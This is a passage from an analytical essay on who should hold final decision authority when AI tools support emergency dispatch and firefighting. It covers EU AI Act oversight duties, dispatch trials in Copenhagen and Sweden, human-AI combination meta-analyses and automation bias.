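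Suppose that leaving a real emergency at low priority is 20 times as bad as a needless upgrade. Under the threshold rule, the dispatcher should then upgrade whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent. If writing the report feels as bad to her as a needless upgrade, her threshold doubles to 2 ÷ 21, or about 10 per cent, even though no official decided to raise it.

The reports are worth keeping because supervisors need to learn why staff override the software, and Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make people more attentive. The problem is that staff have to explain overriding the software but not following it. A dispatch centre could instead ask dispatchers for a few words on a random sample of calls, including those where they agreed with the software.

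Lastly, suppose an official must decide whether to evacuate a town and sees only a red map. She has full power to give the order and good intentions, but she does not know what red means. It could mean a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of fire by midnight, and the scale may or may not already include the value of the houses. She can either follow the map, and so adopt a threshold that someone else chose, or reject it and guess.

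Baum and Laux suggest asking whether a person could have formed the same judgment by independent means. The official could not have done so if the map is her only source. Experience with the software does not necessarily help. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has used a warning system for so long that she sees patients' risks in the system's terms even when she overrides it. The official might learn more from calling the commander at the fire than from extra layers on the map, because the commander can tell her things that did not come from the model.

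### Authority in EU and US law

The EU's AI Act does not define decision authority, but it lists what people must be able to do when they oversee a "high-risk" AI system. It divides the duties between providers, who develop systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. The main provision is Article 14, described here from the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

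Paragraph 4 requires providers to enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The last column shows how Sterz and colleagues match the clauses to their conditions.

| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect malfunctions | Epistemic access |
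| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring it to a safe stop | Causal power, self-control |

Sterz and colleagues point out that clause (c) covers the system's output, but nothing in paragraph 4 mentions its input. The official with the red map would want to know, for example, that the wind data were six hours old. Sterz and colleagues also find almost no legal counterpart to fitting intentions, since the law is concerned with what people do. So the dispatcher with the paperwork might have no complaint under clause (d), because her software lets her override it.

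She might have one under Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A dispatch centre that makes every override burdensome is arguably withholding that support.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires people to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, the deployer may not act until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislators did not write a similar rule for dispatching fire engines and ambulances. As worded, Article 14 allows a system to dispatch an ambulance without waiting for approval, provided that someone can effectively oversee the system.

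EU data protection law comes closer to addressing who really decides. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the court looked at whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. The same reasoning could apply to a patient's priority score that dispatchers almost never change.

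The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include the emergency-service uses in point 5(d) of Annex III, quoted in the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024): AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or sets priorities among them, and AI that triages emergency patients. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a table from the law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

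Software that detects cardiac arrest during a call clearly falls under point 5(d). A program that allocates crews among several fires probably does too, because it sets priorities for sending them. Smoke cameras are a less certain case. They do not classify calls, and whether they are "used to dispatch" may depend on how directly an alert leads to an engine leaving the station. A fire-spread forecast that helps a commander position crews who have already arrived seems to fall outside the wording, as does a flashover warning inside a building. So does the red evacuation map, unless another part of the Act covers it. The Act's separate rules for AI built into regulated products might cover a flashover warning in a firefighter's breathing apparatus. Otherwise, Article 14's duties may not apply to some of the tools closest to life-and-death decisions on the fireground.

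Even a system that point 5(d) covers may not be classified as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Providers judge whether the exemption applies before they put the system on the market. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can still steer it if people rely too much on the tool. In May 2026 the European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which call for a narrow reading of the exemptions, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The guidelines are not binding, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to use them as a benchmark.

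In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, and it requires agencies to provide suitable human oversight of such AI. As in the SCHUFA ruling, the test depends on the role the output plays in the decision. The memorandum covers the US Forest Service, but it does not bind Cal Fire, city fire departments or private companies such as Pano in their own operations.

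### Whether the law can require awareness

Article 14(4)(b) is unusual because it concerns a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that authorities can easily enforce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the user manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the warning has to work. Over-reliance on the system would suggest that the warning had failed, but a single bad decision is weak evidence of over-reliance. A dispatcher who accepted a wrong priority may have trusted the software too much, or she might have made the same mistake without it. Psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and re-enacting a dispatcher's shifts as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

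They conclude that a court would probably have to rely on expert testimony. A psychologist could examine the information staff received and their working conditions, and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. If a log showed that a dispatcher had accepted 200 priorities in a row, each within two seconds, it would be hard to argue that the dispatcher was paying attention.

Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier's example is hiring, where the software's provider, the employer and a court may each define fairness differently. The right decision is easier to establish in dispatch, because hospital records may later show whether a patient had a cardiac arrest. It is harder to establish in evacuation, because if a fire with a 10 per cent chance of reaching a village never arrives, that does not make the evacuation a mistake.

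The duty in clause (b) also covers too few parties. It binds providers, who control the screen and the instructions, but not deployers, who control workload and training, which also affect over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) should be read as giving deployers a matching duty, which is plausible but not explicit in the text.

They also note that the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a cautious provider might encourage people to override the software too often. They suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to put human autonomy first and tolerate some human error. In an ambulance service, patients would bear the consequences whenever someone overrode a correct estimate.

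Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. This would help, but inspectors also need quantities they can measure, such as the number of calls per dispatcher per hour, the time spent on each call and the share of overrides that proved correct. These would be easier to enforce than awareness of automation bias.

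### What firefighters ask for

Firefighters have their own view of what authority requires. Richio (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, interviewed 12 members of the department, which responds to about 300,000 emergencies a year. The interviewees held a range of ranks and averaged nearly 14 years of service.

They wanted information above all. More than 80 per cent valued better data on things like a building's stability, the hazards inside and where crews were. One said the most serious daily challenge was having to make decisions with limited information. More than 60 per cent worried about becoming too dependent on AI, and a similar share advised using it first for non-critical work. One feared that officers might learn which buttons to press without knowing how the software reached its answer.

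Keeping human decision authority was one of the study's seven themes. Participant L said the final decision rests with the incident commander, with or without AI, because the commander will answer for what happens on the fireground. Participant J called AI another tool that provides data and said "the decision is still mine".

Participant L argues that whoever bears the responsibility should have the power. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of situations in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. Both are good reasons to keep power and responsibility together, but they do not establish that the incident commander should hold them, since an agency could give both to someone else.

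The study is a useful record of what some firefighters want, but it cannot show that their preferred arrangement would save more lives. Richio belongs to the department, knew most of the participants, and acknowledges that they may have said what they thought was acceptable. There were only 12 participants, so "more than 60 per cent" can mean as few as eight people. Richio had planned to interview AI developers and policymakers as well, but the results cover only members of the department. The department was still at an early stage with AI, so the participants were mostly describing expectations, which might change after a year of using forecasts, whether reliable or unreliable.

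### Which person should decide

"Human authority" could mean the authority of a dispatcher, a commander, a coordination group or an administrator, and these people see different things. A dispatcher handles one call at a time. She can correct a wrong priority, but she is unlikely to notice that the software underestimates the risk for callers who speak through an interpreter, which someone who reviews a thousand calls might notice. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review performance over many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. They add a layer for compliance with laws and contracts. The dispatcher should be able to override the software on any call, but the people who review many calls should control its settings.

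Such reviews need records, but Firehouse's *AI for Today's Fire Service* reports that many firefighters believe AI is being used to look for reasons to discipline crews. Firefighters who demand human control may therefore be motivated by both a concern for safety and a wish to avoid scrutiny. Departments could partly separate these motives by promising to use review data for discipline only in cases of serious misconduct.

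Incident commanders have a further conflict of interest, because they compete for crews and aircraft. If a commander requests three crews and needs only two, she loses little, but a fire in another county goes without the third. If she requests too few and her fire escapes, she will have to answer for it. She also knows her fire better than anyone who might check the request. Even an honest, careful commander responsible for one fire will naturally ask for more than someone comparing seven. If commanders expect the coordination group to trim their requests, even the scrupulous ones have a reason to inflate them.

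How far commanders do this is an empirical question, and professional norms may restrain them. A commander who wants to stay in charge can also have the opposite incentive, to understate the danger, because under US federal standards she hands over a fire when its complexity exceeds her qualifications.

A shared forecast can help the coordination group spot exaggerated requests. In the earlier example, a crew would reduce the chance of losing a village by 5 percentage points at fire A and by 20 at fire B. If the commander at A also claims 20 points, the group can compare her figure with the forecast and ask why they differ. She may have a good answer, such as an unmapped track that would let the crew get ahead of the flames. The group should ask for facts like this, which it can check, and give less weight to an unsupported claim that her fire is worse than it looks.

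If the coordination group made every decision, its members, who are far from the fire, might give too little weight to the danger to crews they will never meet. The commander on the ground should therefore keep the final say on whether her crew enters a building or holds a ridge. If she exaggerates the danger there, residents may lose protection, so she should have to give her reasons afterwards. The coordination group should decide whether to send her more crews because, unlike her decisions about her own crew, that takes crews away from another fire.

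## Accuracy of people, models and the two together

The Philadelphia firefighters wanted better information from AI and wanted to keep the final decision for themselves. One argument for this arrangement is that it produces the best decisions. Software picks up patterns that people miss, and people know things that the software doesn't, so a person with an estimate should do better than either alone. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

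1. A person with an estimate decides better than a person without one.
2. A person with an estimate decides better than the system would alone.
3. Whoever decides best should have the final say.

The first two concern joint performance, meaning how well a person decides with a system's output, compared with either one alone. Experiments can test both. The third is a moral claim, and someone who thinks only a person can answer for a death might reject it whatever the experiments show.

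Readers can easily mistake evidence that software improves people's decisions for evidence that people using the software decide better than the software would alone. Suppose a dispatcher makes the right choice in 60 cases out of 100 when working alone and in 70 with the software, but the software alone would be right in 80. The software has improved her decisions, but her patients would have done better still if she had always followed its recommendations.

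Whether her final say helps depends on the cases in which she overrides the software. Let d be the share of all cases that she overrides, h the share of those in which her choice is right, and m the share of those in which the software's choice would have been right. Then

joint accuracy = software's accuracy + d × (h − m)

In the example, she might override the software in 20 cases and get 5 right, where the software would have got 15 right. The total number of correct decisions would then fall from 80 to 70. The formula does not include her accuracy when working alone, so a dispatcher who is worse than the software on average can still improve on its results if she overrides it rarely and with good reason, such as knowing that a patient is lying outdoors in January. The formula treats all errors as equally bad. When they aren't, someone has to weigh them, as in the threshold rule.

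### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions until an ambulance arrives. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise more arrests (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). The city's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people, and its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics.

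The software transcribed each call live and, every second, recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a preset threshold, a prominent alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or accept it, and accepting it meant immediately sending an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician.

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the service received 226,130 calls, but the software analysed only 169,049 because the servers lacked capacity. It suspected cardiac arrest in 5,847 of them, and 5,242 were eligible for the trial. For each of these, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers then checked the patients against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and excluded 4,588 calls, most of them false alarms. The others included repeat calls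 about the same incident, arrests that an ambulance crew had witnessed, and calls from people who had already started CPR. That left 654 real arrests, all of which the software had detected.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the cardiac arrests (296 of 318) when they saw the alert and 90.5 per cent (304 of 336) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, and the alerts did not significantly change how often they gave CPR instructions.

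The alerts may have helped despite this result. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for an improvement of 10 percentage points, which turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised more than 90 per cent of these arrests. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without one.

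The exclusions matter more, because the researchers removed the false alarms. The trial therefore measured whether alerts helped dispatchers find arrests, but not whether alerts also led them to send a physician to people who had only fainted. The best evidence on false alarms comes from all 169,049 calls the software analysed, of which 1,110 were confirmed arrests.

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
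| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Dispatchers saw alerts on some of these calls, so the first column does not quite measure people working alone. The software found more of the arrests than dispatchers did, but more than four in five of its alerts were false. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right more often than not.

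Combining dispatchers and software helps most when they fail on different calls. According to a later error analysis summarised by Lee and colleagues, the Copenhagen software tended to miss arrests when callers gave misleading descriptions, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Dispatchers probably find those calls hard too. The trial could not include arrests that the software missed, so it cannot show how many of them a dispatcher would have caught.

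### Whether ignoring the alerts was a mistake

If dispatchers had seen and obeyed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests: 22 that they missed despite an alert and 32 that they missed when the software kept its alert hidden. In the group that saw alerts, they would also have recognised the other 296 arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would also have sent 1,519 more full responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest, increasing the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent. There were 4,283 false alerts in all, but dispatchers had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of those patients, presumably because many were seriously ill in some other way. Obeying every alert would therefore have meant about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. It was the better policy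 if missing an arrest was more than about 28 times as bad as sending a needless full response.

Dispatchers had better grounds for doubting the alerts they disagreed with than the positive predictive value of 17.8 per cent suggests, because that figure also covers the many alerts they agreed with. If none of the 54 missed patients had already received a full response, only about 3 per cent of the alerts that dispatchers disagreed with (54 out of 1,573) were correct.

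Whether 28 needless responses for each extra recognition is acceptable depends on how much recognising an arrest helps the patient, and the trial did not test whether the alerts saved lives. If recognition over the telephone saved one in twenty of the patients whose arrests dispatchers now miss, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 54 extra recognitions would save about three people, with more than 500 needless responses for each person saved. That is about three extra responses a day over the 16 months of the trial, in a city of 1.8 million. Many ambulance services would accept this if they had vehicles to spare. It would not be worthwhile if the physicians were often needed elsewhere, and the 2.7 per cent figure leaves them out because it counts only ambulances.

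So ignoring the alerts may have been a mistake for the service as a whole, although it was the right choice on nearly every call. The service's managers could have calculated the ratio from records of many calls, decided whether to accept it and told dispatchers what to do. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have taught dispatchers more about the alerts.

Under the trial's instructions, dispatchers could either ignore an alert or send two vehicles. The managers could also have given them the option of asking the caller again whether the patient was breathing normally. That takes a few seconds, so, like the warning to the villagers, it is worth doing at a much lower probability than sending two vehicles. The caller might still have given the wrong answer, but the dispatcher would have had a reason to doubt it.

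### Too few ambulances in Sweden

Software has had more effect on the decision of whom to help first when there are not enough ambulances. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, MADLAD, in Uppsala and Västmanland, two Swedish regions with about 500,000 people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. Nurses there answer the calls and set priorities, and a separate dispatcher sends the ambulances. The dispatcher usually keeps one ambulance back for the most urgent calls, so the patients who have to wait are mostly low-priority.

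When an ambulance came free and at least two low-priority adults were waiting, the dispatcher could select them on screen and press a button. The software then calculated a risk score for each patient and randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In the first group, the screen marked the highest-scoring patient and indicated how confident the software was. In the second, it showed neither. In both groups, the dispatcher conferred with the nurses before choosing a patient.

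The software calculated the score from the nurses' notes and the answers they recorded during the call. It combined the predicted chances of four events: abnormal findings when the crew first examined the patient, treatment by the crew, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, and either hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The researchers gave the abnormal findings the most weight.

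The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals and ambulance services calculate from vital signs such as pulse and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or to one of those tied for it. The trial covered 1,245 shortages between February 2021 and December 2024.

| How the first ambulance was assigned | Sickest patient came first |
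|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By a dispatcher without the score | 62.5% |
| By a dispatcher with the score | 68.3% |
| Always to the patient with the highest score (estimate) | 72.2% |

Choosing at random is correct more than half the time because ties count as correct. Dispatchers without the score beat random choice by about 7 percentage points, and those with it by nearly 13. The score led to one more correct choice in every 17 shortages. Dispatchers with the score also chose faster. Their median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, against 202 seconds for those without it, although the researchers had not planned to compare these times.

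The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the score as without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.63. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with several sets of plausible values generated partly at random. They report that changing the starting point of the random number generator can determine whether the result is significant.

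Spangler and colleagues had planned to include 1,500 shortages but stopped early because the trial had to go into a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because of a favourable result, and they had written the code for their main analyses before extracting the outcome data, but stopping early still made the estimate less precise. The groups were also uneven, with 660 shortages in the group with the score and 585 in the group without. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers repeated the process when the screen showed no score, although the patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex. The trial is reasonable evidence of a small improvement, but a second trial could easily find none.

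### What the dispatchers' overrides cost

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the score ranked first in 80.9 per cent of shortages when they could see the score, and in 54.0 per cent when it was hidden. Always following the score would have put the sickest patient first in an estimated 72.2 per cent of cases instead of 68.3.

Dispatchers overrode the score in 19.1 per cent of shortages, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. By the formula for joint accuracy, h − m was therefore about −20 points, meaning that when dispatchers overrode the score, they were right about 20 percentage points less often than the score was. On these figures the second premise is false, because dispatchers with the score were less accurate than the score alone would have been.

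This analysis calls for caution because Spangler and colleagues had not planned it, and nobody tried the arrangement it describes. If the software had made the decisions, nurses who disagreed with it might have changed what they typed into their notes, which would have changed the scores.

The second reason is that NEWS measures how ill patients are when the crew reaches them, which is not always how badly they need an ambulance. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the software, gives the example of a severe allergic reaction, where the patient needs a crew quickly but may need little hospital care afterwards. The study compared the priorities that nurses gave to 13,595 patients in 2018 with those that an earlier version of the score would have given. With the score, the share of top-priority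 patients who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital would have risen from about 15 to 22 per cent. But the share of lowest-priority patients who needed treatment from the ambulance crew would also have risen, from about 61 to 75 per cent. The software was better at predicting what would happen in hospital, which its developers had trained it to do. The version in the later trial also predicted treatment by the crew, so it may have less of this problem.

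The third reason matters most for the question of who should decide. Before pressing the button, dispatchers had to leave out any shortage in which something other than clinical risk would determine who got the ambulance. One patient might be much closer to the free ambulance, or be outdoors and at risk of hypothermia, or already have healthcare staff with them. In such cases the dispatcher knows something that the score may leave out, and her override is most likely to be right. The trial excluded these cases, so it cannot show how much a dispatcher's knowledge helps in them.

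Such circumstances may have been common. During the trial, 12,650 potentially eligible patients waited more than half an hour, which usually indicates a shortage, but dispatchers entered only 4,207 patients. They may have left out some of the others because of these circumstances, and some because they were too busy to press the button. The estimate of 72.2 per cent therefore supports following the score once a dispatcher has ruled out any decisive local fact, but it doesn't support letting the software choose in every shortage.

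### Why the results differ

Both research teams link the disappointing result in Copenhagen to dispatchers not following the alerts. Differences between the two tasks could also explain much of the gap in results. Copenhagen's dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests in the trial, whereas the Swedish dispatchers did only a little better than chance without the score, so they had much more to gain from it. Accepting an alert in Copenhagen also meant sending two vehicles that could otherwise have stayed free. In Sweden the ambulance was going to one of the waiting patients anyway, so following the score used no extra resources.

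If this is right, dispatchers are more likely to accept an estimate that helps them choose between patients than one that means sending more vehicles. Two trials are too few to establish this, and Lee and colleagues found no other randomised trials of AI in dispatch. They rated the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns about bias, and the Swedish trial and all the model-development studies as having a high risk of bias.

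Some of those studies compared a model with people on past calls. In Taiwan a model identified severe road injuries with 75.0 per cent accuracy, against 76.8 per cent for dispatchers. In Singapore a model that sorted calls into three levels of urgency was right 60.8 per cent of the time, against 47.6 per cent for call-centre specialists. The Singapore model overestimated the patient's urgency less often than the specialists did (31.1 per cent of calls against 45.7 per cent) but underestimated it more often (8.1 per cent against 6.7 per cent). For every hundred calls, the model would avoid about 15 overestimates and add between one and two underestimates. A service that considers an underestimate more than about ten times as bad as an overestimate should therefore prefer the specialists.

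Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the power to override. They may be right, but the trials do not directly support the recommendation, because a dispatcher made the final decision in both groups of both trials. The trials randomized only whether the dispatcher saw an estimate. The figures for how the software would have performed alone come from later calculations, and nobody has run a trial in emergency dispatch that randomly varied who makes the final decision.

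### A test on disaster images

One study outside dispatch seems to compare human and AI decisions directly. *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent was right 88 per cent of the time in a series of disaster scenarios, compared with 61 to 66 per cent for people with experience of disasters.

Each scenario had five steps. In the first three, participants looked at Twitter posts with pictures and judged whether a post was informative, what kind of humanitarian issue it showed and how severe the damage was. In the last two, they assessed damage to buildings in satellite and drone images. These tasks are closer to estimating than to deciding, because participants did not have to choose where to send a rescue team or which street to help first.

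The 61 participants included 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and only 12 people the researchers classed as stakeholders in rescue or relief work. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal contacts. The dispatchers in Copenhagen and Sweden, by contrast, were doing their own jobs.

The scoring also favoured the AI. The right answers came from existing labels, which the researchers had simplified by, for example, counting mild damage as "little or no damage". The image and text models that advised the agent had learned from labels of this kind, but a volunteer who had stood in a flooded house might reasonably disagree with those labels. Participants also lost a point each time they asked for more data, although in a real disaster it is often right to ask for another photograph before declaring a building safe. They asked at roughly one step in ten, and the trained agent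 never did.

Some of the agent's published results are also hard to reconcile. Dcruz and colleagues report that it earned the full five points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios but give its average score as 1.4, which cannot be the average for the same set of scenarios.

Even if the agent's advantage is real, the study does not test the argument for giving humans the final say. Participants never saw the models' output, so the study did not measure how people and AI would have performed together.

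### Evidence from hundreds of experiments

The broadest evidence on how people and AI perform together comes from laboratory experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

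People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which supports the first premise, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the second premise held in an experiment depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

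Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. That would explain why people overrode the AI in the right cases when classifying birds but had little basis for deciding when to disagree with it about reviews.

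The Swedish result fits this pattern, since the score predicted NEWS better than the dispatchers did and their overrides lowered accuracy. The Copenhagen software fits less clearly, because it was better than dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests but worse at avoiding false alarms.

The average loss may be a little smaller than it looks. In each experiment the researchers compared the combination with people alone or the AI alone, whichever had scored higher, and with few participants or questions, the higher score is partly luck. This bias is probably too small to explain a loss of half a standard deviation in the experiments where the AI was stronger. An agency choosing between a dispatcher and a model also has to decide before it knows which will do better.

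Most of the tasks were also unlike emergency work. About 85 per cent of the results came from choices among fixed options, and the participants included students and people recruited online. They were generally given the same material as the AI. An incident commander can smell smoke and talk to her crew, so she may have much more information than her software. The experiments therefore apply better to an analyst who is given the same image as the smoke-detection software than to a commander at a fire.

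In a newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it adds little about the kind of risk score used in the Swedish trial.

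It also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The Swedish trial also divided the work. The dispatcher first judged whether distance, cold or help already at the scene should decide the matter, and the software compared the patients only if none of these did.

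### From better decisions to a final say

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analysis shows that this arrangement is often less accurate than a good model alone, but it therefore provides little evidence about other arrangements.

Even where people have useful knowledge, they may not need the final say, because they could give that knowledge to the software. A dispatcher who knows that a patient is outdoors, for example, could enter that fact and let the software include it in the score. This works only for facts that the developers anticipated and gave the software some way of weighing. If a caller mentions that the lift is broken and the patient weighs 150 kilograms, the dispatcher can see at once why that matters, but the software may have no way to take it into account.

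The accuracy argument for human authority is therefore strongest when people often know something relevant that the system cannot use. When both have the same information and the system has proved better on local cases, accuracy favours giving the system the final say. An agency can find out which kind of decision it has by recording every disagreement and checking later which choice was right. A service with enough evidence that the software was safe could also run the missing trial. In low-priority shortages where no local fact settles the choice, it could randomly assign half to the dispatcher's choice and half to the software's, then compare patients' outcomes.

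## Following the estimate too much or too little

The Swedish dispatchers lowered their accuracy by overriding a risk score that was usually better than their own judgement. People can also make the opposite mistake and follow a system when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses a definition that also requires people to be able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, so someone who accepts every recommendation from a good system is complying with it rather than relying on it appropriately.

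Suppose software assigns 100 calls to high or low priority and gets 80 right. Two dispatchers, A and B, each override it 20 times.

| | Software right (80 calls) | Software wrong (20 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher follows it | Appropriate: A 80, B 64 | Over-reliance: A 0, B 16 |
| Dispatcher overrides it | Under-reliance: A 0, B 16 | Appropriate: A 20, B 4 |

Dispatcher A overrides only the 20 calls that the software got wrong, so all 100 end up with the right priority. Dispatcher B overrides one call in five whether the software is right or wrong, and only 68 end up right, compared with 80 if B had overridden none. Both dispatchers override 20 per cent of calls, so a manager who looked only at that rate could not tell that A's overrides fixed every error and B's did harm.

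Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because people and software often make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion from an AI gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who never saw the wrong suggestion made the matching mistake in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 29 errors are not clear evidence of heavy over-reliance. Most researchers therefore now ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, to see who changes their mind and in which direction.

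### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, without enough checking. It leads to omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, people miss a danger because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a plume that the software did not flag. In a commission error, people act on a wrong output despite contrary evidence, as when a dispatcher keeps a call at the low priority the system assigned even though the caller has said that the patient is turning blue.

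*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for both in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

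Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was actually 94 per cent.

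Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. The aid would have done more harm than good if those 12 events had mattered nearly twice as much as the others. An emergency service therefore needs to know which cases its software gets wrong as well as how many.

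Pilots have more at stake than students but made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false engine-fire message appeared on the cockpit display. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although their briefing had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A fire service that wants to know whether its staff check alerts should therefore look at the logs as well as ask the staff.

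### Professionals against the clock

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 clinicians with training in trauma care on 12 simulated cases based on real emergencies at a children's hospital. They heard a report on each patient and had about two minutes in all to decide on treatment, including whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases they had no support, in others a screen summarised the findings, and in the rest it also showed recommendations once the report ended. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

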